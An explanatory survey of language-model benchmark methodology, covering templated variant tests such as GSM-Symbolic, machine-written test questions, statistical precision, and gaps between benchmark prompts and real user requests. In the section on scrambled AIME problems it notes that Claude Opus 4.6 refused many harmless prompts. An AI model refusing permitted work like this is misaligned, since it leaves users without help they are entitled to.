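Changing only the names made little difference to scores, but changing the numbers lowered them more. Memorised answers would produce this pattern, since 14 is still right if the toys get a new owner but wrong if their number changes. Harder arithmetic would produce it too. Mirzadeh and colleagues went further, hypothesising that the models of the time could not reason logically and were imitating solution steps from their training data.

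### Was the drop more than chance?

Mirzadeh and colleagues were struck by how much scores varied among the 50 parallel tests. For Gemma2-9b, the best and worst were more than 12 points apart. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, 2025) replied that such a spread would be expected from chance alone. On a 100-question test, Gemma2-9b's average of 79.1% implies a standard deviation of 4.1 points, and the observed standard deviation was only 3.0.

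A more serious objection is that the original score rests on just 100 questions, so it is uncertain by several points however many variants anyone generates. When Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately, only 3 of the 25 did significantly worse on the variants, and one did significantly better. Two of these four results are doubtful because the published variant averages and standard deviations for Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b are identical to those for their instruction-tuned versions, which looks like a copying error. Ivanova and colleagues also tested seven models from different families together and found weak evidence of an overall decline (p = 0.047 for the largest model in each family and 0.078 for the smallest).

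Their test for single models was too likely to miss real drops, though, because it treated the originals and the variants as unrelated questions. Both come from the same templates, so a hard template lowers both scores, and a test that allows for this can detect smaller drops. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models and accounted for differences in difficulty between templates. Eight models showed a statistically significant drop, before correction for testing 20 models at once.

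Mirzadeh and colleagues answered the critics in a later version of their paper. They argue that a true reasoner who can solve a problem will always solve it when the names change, so answers shouldn't be treated as weighted coin tosses. They concede that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions. Their standard is reasonable for deciding whether a model is an ideal reasoner, and the models plainly were not. It doesn't settle whether the original scores were inflated, because the models could have done unusually well on the original 100 questions by chance.

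A rough way to check for luck is to treat the original questions as a 51st parallel test. Gemma2-9b's 87% is then 2.6 standard deviations above its average on the other 50, which would be unusual by chance. The figure is 1.8 for o1-preview and almost zero for GPT-4o. Some models probably had inflated scores, but GPT-4o, the best non-"reasoning" model, showed no sign of it.

### Were the variants harder?

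In the toy problem, the template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the number of bouncy balls from 85 to 200, so it could never produce the original question, which has 62 toys and 14 balls. Ivanova and colleagues estimated how often two small models would get all three arithmetic steps right with the template's numbers and with smaller ones closer to the original. Phi-3.5-mini's estimated rate was 82.1% with the template's numbers and 86.6% with the smaller ones. That gap is 4.5 points, compared with the model's 5.9-point drop on the whole test. For Llama3-8B, the rates were 98.2% and 99.0%. These estimates cover only one template of 100, but Długosz and colleagues compared all the numbers in both sets and confirmed that the variants' numbers are larger.

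Once the size of the numbers was controlled for, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. That doesn't prove that large numbers caused all of it, since adding a control also makes a real effect harder to detect. The evidence is stronger for Microsoft's Phi-2, where the drop disappeared when the model wrote a short program to do the arithmetic.

If problems take four steps, arithmetic errors would explain about two points of Gemma2-9b's eight-point drop on the variants. The model got 98.3% of its calculations right on the variants, against 98.9% on the original questions. Over four steps, these rates give a 93.4% chance of getting every calculation right instead of 95.7%. Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued from the small difference per calculation that arithmetic could not be the main problem. Długosz and colleagues also found that number size had little effect on this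 model, and could explain its drop only by patterns learned in training.

For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant under any of the four alternative prompts, which changed how the worked examples presented their solutions. A gap that depends on the layout of the examples is poor evidence for any general claim about reasoning, positive or negative.

### What counts as irrelevant?

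The results on irrelevant clauses held up better statistically, as every model did significantly worse when such clauses were added. The dispute is about whether the clauses were irrelevant. When a question mentions small kiwis, for example, a reader may reasonably suspect that their size affects the answer.

*GSM-NoOp* was never public, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a new set in the same style. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 added a clause to each of 1,000 questions, of which 945 were usable. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 then answered them, and accuracy fell by about as much as in 2024. But many of the clauses could change the answer. In one, a review turned three of a basketball player's three-point baskets into two-pointers. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 clauses irrelevant, and on those the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which could be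 due to chance.

A test of 117 questions could easily miss a real drop of a few points, but not one of 30 points. The filter also makes the test easier, because it removes any clause that confuses GPT-5.5, and such clauses may confuse other strong models for the same reasons. A second model, used as a check, kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero. The ambiguity explanation is therefore convincing for these new questions, but less so for the examples that Mirzadeh and colleagues published. In one of them, o1-preview was asked for the current cost of some school supplies, and it cut the prices by 10% because they had been cheaper last year.

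### New problems written by people

Templates can only produce new versions of old problems, and they can easily make those problems harder. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) uses newly written problems instead. The researchers' company, Scale AI, paid people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models. The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones with the same number of steps. A second person then solved each problem independently, and the answers matched for 1,419 of the initial 2,108 problems. After a quality audit, the researchers discarded more problems so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

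They then tested whether the two sets were equally hard. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 of the new ones. Two models trained only on data from before GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both. If anything, the new set is slightly easier, perhaps because the second solver's check removed confusing problems. A drop in scores on GSM1k is therefore much harder to attribute to difficulty than a drop on GSM-Symbolic.

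Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Most versions of Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models did worse, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops (a rank correlation of about 0.6), which suggests that they had memorised some of it.

A model that had memorised some of the questions could still solve new ones. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop. The company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test.

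### Variant tests from 2025 and 2026

GSM8K is now too easy to separate the leading models, so later variant tests mostly use harder questions. In *VAR-MATH*, Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025) made templates from American contest problems, including 49 of the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares olympiad problems with altered versions of them. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds two kinds of typing error without changing the mathematics.

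For code, *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) uses CruxEval, in which a model reads a short program and predicts its output. The researchers gave 684 of the programs ten new inputs each.

| Change | Benchmark | Model | Original | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers | AIME 2024 | o4-mini-high | 91.8% | 89.0% |
| New numbers | AIME 2025 | o4-mini-high | 93.4% | 87.0% |
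| Altered problems | Olympiad problems | Grok 4 | 75.0% | 73.1% |
| Altered problems | Olympiad problems | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.7% | 68.2% |
| Typing errors | GSM8K (100 questions) | GPT-5.4 | 97% | 93% or 82% |
| New inputs | CruxEval | GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | about 80% |
| New inputs | CruxEval | Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | about 99% |

In mathematics, strong models typically lose two to six points when the problems are changed, though some of that loss may be because the new problems are harder. Weaker models lose more: Qwen2.5-MATH-7B, a small model, fell from 36.9% to 22.7% on problems from the AMC, an easier contest in the same series as the AIME. Newer models have since replaced all of those in the table, so these gaps may be out of date.

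The code results are more surprising, because GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro tied on the original programs but only GPT-5.2 did much worse on new inputs. Gemini's steady score suggests that the new inputs weren't much harder. But Gemini wasn't robust to every kind of change. When an input made the program crash, Gemini named the right error only 49% of the time, compared with 72% for the much smaller GPT-5 Nano.

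The headline drops in variant tests are often larger than the ones above because they use a stricter score. Yao and colleagues recommend giving credit only if a model solves every version of a problem, usually five. Under that rule, o4-mini-high's score on AIME 2024 falls from 91.8% to 78.1%. Part of this drop would occur even if changing the numbers in a problem had no effect, since five attempts give a model five chances to make a mistake. A model with an independent 89% chance of solving each version would solve all five only 56% of the time. A fairer baseline would come from asking the original question five times and applying the same rule.

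*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) scrambled the text of AIME problems without changing the mathematics, for example by reversing the words or writing them in a zigzag. The prompt explained how to undo the scrambling. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro largely kept their accuracy, while open models' accuracy fell by up to 54% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts, so its lower score isn't evidence that it is worse at mathematics. The other models' scores also depend on both unscrambling the text and solving the problem, and answers that ran past the length limit counted as wrong.

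Published variants can enter training data and stop being new to models, as *GSM-SEM* (2026) points out. The paper proposes continually generating new variants that change a question's meaning but keep its original answer.

### Numbers that work out neatly

Variants can also have the same limitations as the original questions. For example, Bean and colleagues warn that AIME problems use neat numbers that are easy to work with without a calculator. Changing the numbers helps only if the template allows less convenient ones.

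One of the AMC problems that Yao and colleagues adapted asks for x + y, where x and y are positive, y³ = x² and (y − x)² = 4y². The solution takes the square root of the coefficient 4 and reaches 36. Their template sets that coefficient to 4, 9, 16, 25 or 36, all perfect squares. If it were 5, the same method would give 22 + 10√5, or about 44.36. A model could solve all five versions without handling an irrational square root.

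This doesn't weaken a claim about contest mathematics, where neat numbers are normal. But engineers and accountants regularly work with untidy numbers, and the score may overstate how well a model would do on their problems. The size of the overestimate depends partly on the tools available. In the tests by Długosz and colleagues, the effect of large numbers was no longer significant once models could use a program for the arithmetic, but a program doesn't help when a model sets up the wrong calculation.

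### How many questions is a thousand?

Near copies also make a score less precise than it looks. If a model fails one version of a problem, it will probably fail the others, so each extra version adds less information than a new problem would.

Suppose a benchmark has n items in groups of m, and the results of any two items in the same group have correlation r. If σ² is the variance of a single result, the variance of the average score is σ²(1 + (m − 1)r)/n, compared with σ²/n for unrelated items. The benchmark is therefore only as precise as a test with this many unrelated items:

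effective size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With 1,000 items in groups of 10 and a within-group correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 1,000/5.5, or about 182. At a score of 80%, this raises the standard error from 1.3 points to 3.0 and widens the 95% interval from about ±2.5 points to nearly ±6. The effective sample size would be 1,000 if the correlation were 0, and 100, or one per group, if it were 1.

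A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for variants from a template. All 50 parallel tests in GSM-Symbolic use the same 100 templates, so differences in difficulty between templates don't add to the spread of scores. That is why Gemma2-9b's scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points instead of 4.1. The ratio of the variances, (3.0/4.1)², is about 0.54, which implies a correlation of about 0.46 between versions of the same problem. By the formula, the 5,000 questions then count as about 210 unrelated ones. Generating a million versions would raise that only to about 217, because the limit is the number of templates divided by the correlation. Writing another hundred templates would double that limit.

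Real groups vary in size, so Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that needs no single value of r. The method starts with the ordinary variance of the average score and, for every pair of questions in the same group, adds the product of their deviations from the average, divided by n². If a model tends to get the questions in a group right or wrong together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller, who works at Anthropic, applied the method to the company's models on three benchmarks. The last column below is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

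| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H (questions about passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, but it is a less precise test because it has roughly 16 questions per passage, while RACE-H has three or four.

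Repeated attempts at the same question form a group too. Golikov and colleagues had open models try every AIME problem 16 times, which gives 480 answers for a year's 30 problems. The repetition averages out a model's inconsistency, but the test still has only 30 problems. *evalci* (2026) introduces a software library that makes these corrections automatically.

Grouping also affects comparisons between models. Miller advises comparing two models question by question, because both tend to find the same questions hard and this shared difficulty cancels out. If each score has a standard error of 3.0 points and the results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 3.0 points, or √(3.0² + 3.0² − 2 × 0.5 × 3.0 × 3.0), instead of 4.2 for separate tests. A three-point lead is then one standard error and could easily be luck. With 1,000 unrelated questions, the same lead would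 be more than two standard errors.

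## Do machine-written questions give the same scores as human-written ones?

Unlike a template, a language model can write new questions on almost any subject in seconds. Nearly a third of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' survey include questions written by language models. Models often score higher or lower on these questions than on human-written ones. Model rankings are more consistent between the two kinds of question, except when the models are close in ability or one of them wrote the test.

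### Where the answers come from

Machine-made questions differ mainly in how their makers get the reference answer. When questions are built from a template, a program calculates the answer. When a model writes a question about a source text, such as an encyclopedia article, it usually supplies the answer too, and a reader can check that answer against the text. When a model rewords a human question, the original answer is still correct if the meaning hasn't changed. Some makers give the model only a description and no source text, and the description can then serve as the answer. For example, a document requested on "chemistry" is labeled "chemistry", which is correct if the model followed the request. Models can also write just part of an item, such as the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro.

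### A generation pipeline, step by step

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, used GPT-4-Turbo to remake parts of two reading tests, DROP and CondaQA. DROP requires counting, comparing or calculating with facts from a Wikipedia passage. CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation. In one passage, a fire destroys nearly everything a man owns except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could use the guitar afterwards. In an edited version, the fire also destroys the guitar, which changes the answer.

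1. **Seed.** The model received a passage from the original test and, for CondaQA, the negating word. The new test therefore covers no more subjects than the old one.
2. **Prompt.** The instructions for the original human writers produced mostly invalid questions, so the researchers split the job into smaller tasks. For CondaQA, the model identified what the passage negated, reversed it, considered what followed and only then wrote a question. Gill and colleagues suspect that this recipe may have made the questions easier as well as more often valid.
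3. **Filter.** The model wrote eight questions per passage, and the researchers kept the first that passed several checks, such as needing no outside knowledge. Each check was another request to a model. A filter like this favours questions whose validity a model can recognise, so it may discard a subtle question that a person would have kept.
4. **Review.** One researcher read 16 questions at a time, revised the prompt and repeated the process, then read a larger sample. In the end, 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions were valid.

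All 16 trial questions from the final DROP prompt were good. A generator that gets 17% of its questions wrong would still produce 16 good ones in a row about one time in twenty, so the later drop to 88.7% is unsurprising.

Other pipelines replace the human reviewer with more models. Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025), in *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*, built arithmetic problems in steps and discarded a step if any of several checking models got a different answer. This removes many errors, but it also removes any correct step that one of the checkers cannot solve. It misses an error when all the checkers make the same one as the generator.

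### Are the generated questions easier?

Gill and colleagues tested five models on the human-written and generated versions. They used only generated questions that a researcher judged valid and whose answers at least two of three people agreed on. The CondaQA scores below are percentages correct, and the DROP scores measure word overlap between the response and the reference answer.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
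|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated questions, and the researchers conclude that generation makes easier tests. The DROP results support this less than they appear to, because the human-written questions came from a small, unusually hard set that other researchers had picked out to edit. GPT-4o scored 83.1 on 1,000 ordinary DROP questions and 84.8 on the generated ones, so the generated questions may be about as hard as typical DROP questions.

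The CondaQA gains are smaller and rest on only 59 generated questions. If the human-written sample was about the same size, each gain has a standard error of 7 or 8 points, so even GPT-4o's 14-point gain could just about be due to chance. Still, the generated questions could plausibly be easier. They averaged 18 words, compared with 27 for the human-written ones, and Gill and colleagues think the human writers were more creative and took more liberties with the rules. When 16 language-processing researchers compared the two kinds, they often preferred the generated material because it followed the rules more closely. Checking the questions only for validity would not have revealed any loss of difficulty.

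The two tests also ranked the models differently on CondaQA, where GPT-4o moved from last to first. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests cannot yet reliably replace human ones, even for comparing models. But with so few questions, the scores are too close to establish a real change of order. On DROP, the five models kept the same order.

In another replication, *YourBench* (2025) used Wikipedia articles to remake seven MMLU subjects and tested eight models on both versions. The new questions were harder, but the models' average scores ranked them in the same order, with a correlation of 0.96. The paper counts only seven averages for the eight models and doesn't explain the missing one. For single subjects, the correlation was only 0.38, so a generated test could rank the models well overall and still be a poor guide to which one does best on law. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations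 of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) remade parts of MMLU-Pro in a similar way, and scores on the new questions had a correlation of 0.78 with scores on the originals.

*Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark* (Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad, 2024) had already found that synthetic tests reproduce models' rankings better than their scores. Six models imitated six human-made datasets and then took all the resulting tests. In one dataset, ATIS, models must identify what an airline customer wants. Averaged over the six generators, the synthetic versions of ATIS ranked the models almost as the real one did (a rank correlation of 0.94), but the mean squared difference in scores was 0.06, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 24 points. The rankings matched less well when the task was to pick out names in political texts, where the rank correlation fell to 0.20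 under a scoring rule that gave credit for partial matches.

Generated questions can be easier or harder than the originals, so no standard correction can convert scores on one kind to scores on the other.

### Does a model do better on its own questions?

A model might find its own questions easy because they suit its knowledge or style. A high score on its own test doesn't prove this, since the test may be easy for everyone and the model may simply be good. Maheshwari and colleagues proposed a "bias factor" that allows for both. Write m(K, D) for model K's score on test D, and Dᵢ for the test that model i generated. K's lead on a test is

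lead(K, D) = m(K, D) − average score of all the models on D

and its bias factor is

lead(K, D_K) − average of lead(K, Dᵢ) over the other generators i

Suppose a model scores 0.90 on its own test, where the average is 0.80, and beats the average by 0.04 on the other models' tests. Its bias factor is 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06, so writing the test raised its lead over the average by about six points.

Maheshwari and colleagues report that smaller models favour data they generated themselves more than larger models do, but their figures support this for only one of the three model families. Mixtral-8x7B had an average bias factor, the paper's measure of this preference, of 0.061, against 0.016 for the larger Mixtral-8x22B. More than half of the smaller model's total across the six datasets came from a single dataset. In the other two families, the larger model had the higher bias factor. GPT-4o's was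 higher than GPT-4o-mini's. The paper gives Llama-3-70B's average as −0.095, but this is the sum over the six datasets. The correct average is −0.016, which is higher than the smaller Llama's.

In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found a clearer effect with seven models. They divided each model's score by the average score of all seven. This ratio was 0.10 higher on a model's own mathematics questions than on MATH, a human-written set, and 0.06 higher on its own language questions than on MMLU-Pro. To find out why, they had models reword human questions, supply reference answers to human questions, and write questions that another model reworded. Wrong reference answers were the largest source of bias, accounting for 67% of it in mathematics and 80% in language. The choice of subject matter came next, then style. These shares are rough, because the three effects add up to more than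 the total and OpenAI's o3-mini stood in for human annotators.

Wrong answers in the key favor the model that wrote the test, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. If a model writes a 100-question test with 10 wrong answers in the key, then repeats eight of those mistakes when it takes the test and gets the other 90 questions right, it scores 98%. A model that answers all 100 questions correctly scores 90%.

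Three language models each ranked higher on translation tests they had written themselves, which had no stored answers. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts in each of four languages, including Bemba and Aymara, and then translate all the texts into English. They compared each model's rank on its own test with its average rank on the other two models' tests. When an independent program scored the translations, Gemini ranked 0.12 places higher on its own test, GPT 0.24 and Claude 0.09. When the model that wrote the test also graded the translations, these advantages grew to 0.26, 0.29 and 0.55 places respectively, and each model ranked itself first.

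This may be because each model's texts were more like one another than like the other models' texts, even across topics, and 22% of Gemini's contained heavy repetition. The models also seemed to avoid writing what they could not translate. When Gemini had to supply a reference translation with each Bemba text, its error score fell from 8.49 to 2.73.

The advantage from writing the test almost disappeared with English source texts. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern for chatbot prompts. They report almost no self-bias in English and Korean, but GPT-4.1's advantage was about 0.2 places in both languages, the same as in Bemba. Generated tests worked better for comparing models much weaker than the generator, because the gaps in quality were larger than the bias.

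### When a template asks a leading question

Generated questions can also be better than templated ones. IssueBench, by Röttger and colleagues, tests models' political leanings by inserting phrases about political issues into templates drawn from real chat logs. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) extended IssueBench from writing tasks to requests for information and opinions. The paper compared the templated prompts with real prompts and with prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote after seeing 20 real examples.

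Three people ranked 120 sets of three prompts (one real, one generated and one templated) by how likely a real person was to have typed them. Ties were allowed, and a lower rank meant more likely. The real prompts had an average rank of 1.25, the generated ones 1.26 and the templated ones 1.53. But the three people often disagreed (their agreement was 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the near tie between real and generated prompts is weak evidence that they are equally realistic.

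Chalkidis then gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini 2,700 templated and 2,700 generated prompts. Three other models rated the political lean of each response from −2 to +2, with 0 as neutral. For prompts that were meant to be neutral, the average lean was 0.48 points from zero with templated prompts and 0.07 with generated ones. Climate change and the war in Ukraine accounted for 85% of this difference. When asked for information about climate change, the model leaned towards urgent action by 1.63 points with templated prompts and 0.39 with generated ones.

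The template's wording probably explains much of this gap. Its neutral phrase was "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which presupposes that a response is needed. Researchers who used only templates could therefore mistake the effect of a leading question for a model's political opinion. It is less certain whether the generated prompts measure the model's lean correctly, because there were too few real prompts to measure it for comparison.

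### The case for generation

Gill and colleagues found that generating questions was orders of magnitude cheaper than having people write them, but careful checking reduces the saving. They paid $1,744 for 1,242 human answers, or about $1.40 each, to find out which of their generated questions had a clear answer. A benchmark maker can limit this cost by reusing a tested pipeline and checking only a sample of each new batch.

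Machine-written questions are also easy to replace once models have trained on them. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) tests library cataloguing with 62,899 documents written by 25 models. Its software can generate a new set after a model's training cutoff, so the model cannot have seen those documents. Bommarito notes that this is a limited defence. New documents can still share the generators' style, and some search models rank machine-written text above equivalent human text.

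Test makers can also control the difficulty of machine-written questions. If a model writes a hard problem and then solves it to get the reference answer, the problem can't be harder than the model can solve. Patel and colleagues avoid this limit by starting with an easy problem and adding to it. Suppose the answer to a problem is that Jack has 4 pens. The generator adds that Jill has three times as many and asks how many she has, without stating the 4. The checking models are given the 4 and only have to verify the last step, while the model being tested has to solve the whole chain. The pipeline can therefore produce problems that its checkers can't reliably solve in one go. The best of 15 models scored only about 40% to 60% on the resulting tests of arithmetic, programming and document reading.

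The best reason to generate questions may be to cover rare cases. Chalkidis found only four real prompts about the recent conflict between Iran and the US and Israel, because the chat logs were older than the conflict. In libraries, subject and genre tend to go together, so a model could seem to recognise a document's subject when it is recognising the genre. SHELF separates the two with documents that few libraries hold, such as sermons about biotechnology, which makes it possible to tell which one a model is using.

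Generated tests may also distinguish better between models. *CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models find information in document collections. Generated tests gave a clear winner in all 12 comparisons, while human-written tests did so in only 4. This is useful if the winning models are in fact better, but a test biased towards one model would also produce clear winners.

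### Checking a generated test

A model that answers questions well does not necessarily write good ones. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) scored models as test designers in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Each designer received a summary of an existing benchmark's topics and quotas for difficulty and format. A panel of models answered the questions, and automatic checks removed faulty ones, leaving 14,893 of 16,669. The failure rate ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5 mini to 14.1% for Qwen3-Next. Skill at answering questions correlated only modestly with skill at designing them (rank correlation of about 0.37).

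The study also measured discrimination, or how strongly success on a question correlates with success on the rest of the test. Designers that wrote more faulty questions also tended to write questions that discriminated less (a correlation of −0.62), which Zheng and colleagues attribute to ambiguity. Ambiguity could well have this effect, but the correlation is based on only six designers and shrinks to about −0.15 without GPT-5 mini.

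Three checks address most of the problems above.

In the MMLU-Pro remake, people checked 120 questions, 20 from each of six subject areas, against the source documents. If reviewers find no errors in a random sample of n questions, the true error rate is probably below 3/n, or 2.5% for 120 questions. Reviewers should answer the questions themselves before seeing the stored answers, so that a plausible wrong answer doesn't sway them. They should also record how hard each question is, because a valid question may still be too easy.

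Drawing questions from several models reduces the advantage each has on its own questions. Yuan and colleagues had models pool their topics, reword each other's questions and compare answers, then gave less weight to tests that disagreed with the combined result. The average correlation with human-written benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. This method doesn't remove mistakes that all the models share or add questions that none of them would write. A benchmark maker with only one model can still discard questions that are too similar. When Xu and colleagues kept the most varied quarter of each model's texts instead of the most repetitive quarter, GPT's advantage fell from 0.30 to 0.20 places and Claude's disappeared.

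The same models should be tested on both the machine-written and human-written questions, preferably including the model that wrote the questions and some models from other companies. Bommarito compared SHELF with passages from old books and real library records and found that model rankings carried over better than scores. SHELF can therefore be used to compare models, but not to estimate their accuracy on a real catalogue. The human-written set can be much smaller than the generated one, but 59 questions are too few to tell close models apart. With 400 questions in each set and scores near 80%, the difference between a model's two scores has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the comparison could detect a gap of about six points but not a two-point gap.

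## Do test prompts resemble what people ask?

Benchmark prompts are usually complete, tidy and solvable, whether a person, a template or a model writes them, and the model being tested usually gets one turn to answer. In one GSM8K problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must calculate how long he needs to have 60. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is 5 hours.

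Someone planning a real snowball fight might type "how early should we start making snowballs for saturday". The question leaves out how fast they work, how fast the snow melts and how many snowballs they want, which they may not have decided. They will supply the missing facts over several messages, if the model asks or they think of them. The question may also have no answer, since the pile would never grow if snowballs melted as fast as people made them.

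### What people type

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises a study of 1.5 million conversations. According to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, about 29% of use is practical guidance, such as tutoring and everyday advice. Seeking information grew from 14% to 24% of use, while writing fell from 36% to 24%. Writing still makes up 40% of work-related messages.

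Much of what people ask has no single right answer. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) gives "rewrite this HR complaint" as a typical work request. A complaint has many acceptable rewrites, and the best one depends on the outcome the writer wants, which the request doesn't include.

Figures on why people use chatbots are less certain than figures on what they ask about, partly because studies define work differently. Microsoft's *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) counts personal websites as work if they could raise the user's earnings. The labels also vary in accuracy. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, a program that sorted conversations into work, coursework and personal use agreed well with human labels (kappa = 0.82). It was much worse at telling whether users were asking for something or just expressing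 themselves, and only 35% of the conversations it labelled "expressing" belonged there.

Developers' requests to coding agents also tend to be less detailed and more casual than benchmark tasks. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects more than 229,000 prompts from developers who let a tool record their sessions with coding agents. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compares 718 opening requests from this collection with 1,229 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and its harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. In 88% of the real requests, the developer described only the problem, sometimes with an extra detail such as a link. Only 7% of the benchmark tasks were this sparse; the rest included facts such as how to reproduce the bug or what the program should do instead. Most real requests were casual (87%), while most benchmark tasks were formal (94%).

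Part of this contrast is deliberate, because the developers who screened SWE-bench Verified removed vague descriptions. The comparison also somewhat exaggerates the difference, because Kim and colleagues kept only the first request of each session, and developers may have supplied more facts later in the session.

### Medical advice with and without the public

The clearest evidence that these differences matter comes from a randomised study of medical advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors independently listed the relevant conditions.

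Participants imagined having the symptoms in one or two scenarios. They chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses. The models also answered the same questions alone, with the full text of each scenario.

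| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer named one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

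Participants who used a model chose an action about as well as the control group but were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of at most about 48% for that group.

Success at naming conditions fell in two stages. It dropped by about 26 points on average when participants described the symptoms themselves. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read, participants began with incomplete information, and they added symptoms later in only seven of those. Success then fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

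The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described the bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other, correctly, to seek emergency care.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap in naming conditions. An answer needed only one correct condition and wrong ones weren't penalized, so a long list had a better chance than a short one. The question about what to do allowed only one choice, so it is a fairer comparison. On that question, the models alone averaged 56.3%, at least 12 points more than the people using them.

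Bean and colleagues also checked whether an ordinary benchmark would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. The models' scores were mostly above the 60% pass mark and largely unrelated to how well participants did. In several cases a model scored above 80% on a condition while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. Some conditions had only six or ten questions, so the lack of correlation is partly noise, but noise is unlikely to explain why the benchmark score was higher than the participants' score in 56 of 60 comparisons.

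The researchers collected the data in late 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms. Participants also worked from a written scenario, whereas a real patient could check whether their neck was stiff.

### One fact at a time

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 benchmark instructions, including the snowball problem, into short pieces so they could change when models received the information without changing the information itself. A small model played the user. For the snowball problem, it first asked how long it would be before Jay was ready, then revealed at most one more piece per turn. As a control, the researchers gave models all the pieces at once as a list.

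GPT-4o solved 93.8% of the original GSM8K problems, 91.9% when they were reworded as lists and 67.9% in conversation. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores with lists averaged 95.1% of the original scores, so the rewording caused little of the drop in conversation. Scores in conversation were 39% lower than the original scores, so a score of 90 would typically fall to about 55. They fell this far even though the model could make several attempts in a conversation, which ended as soon as it gave a correct answer.

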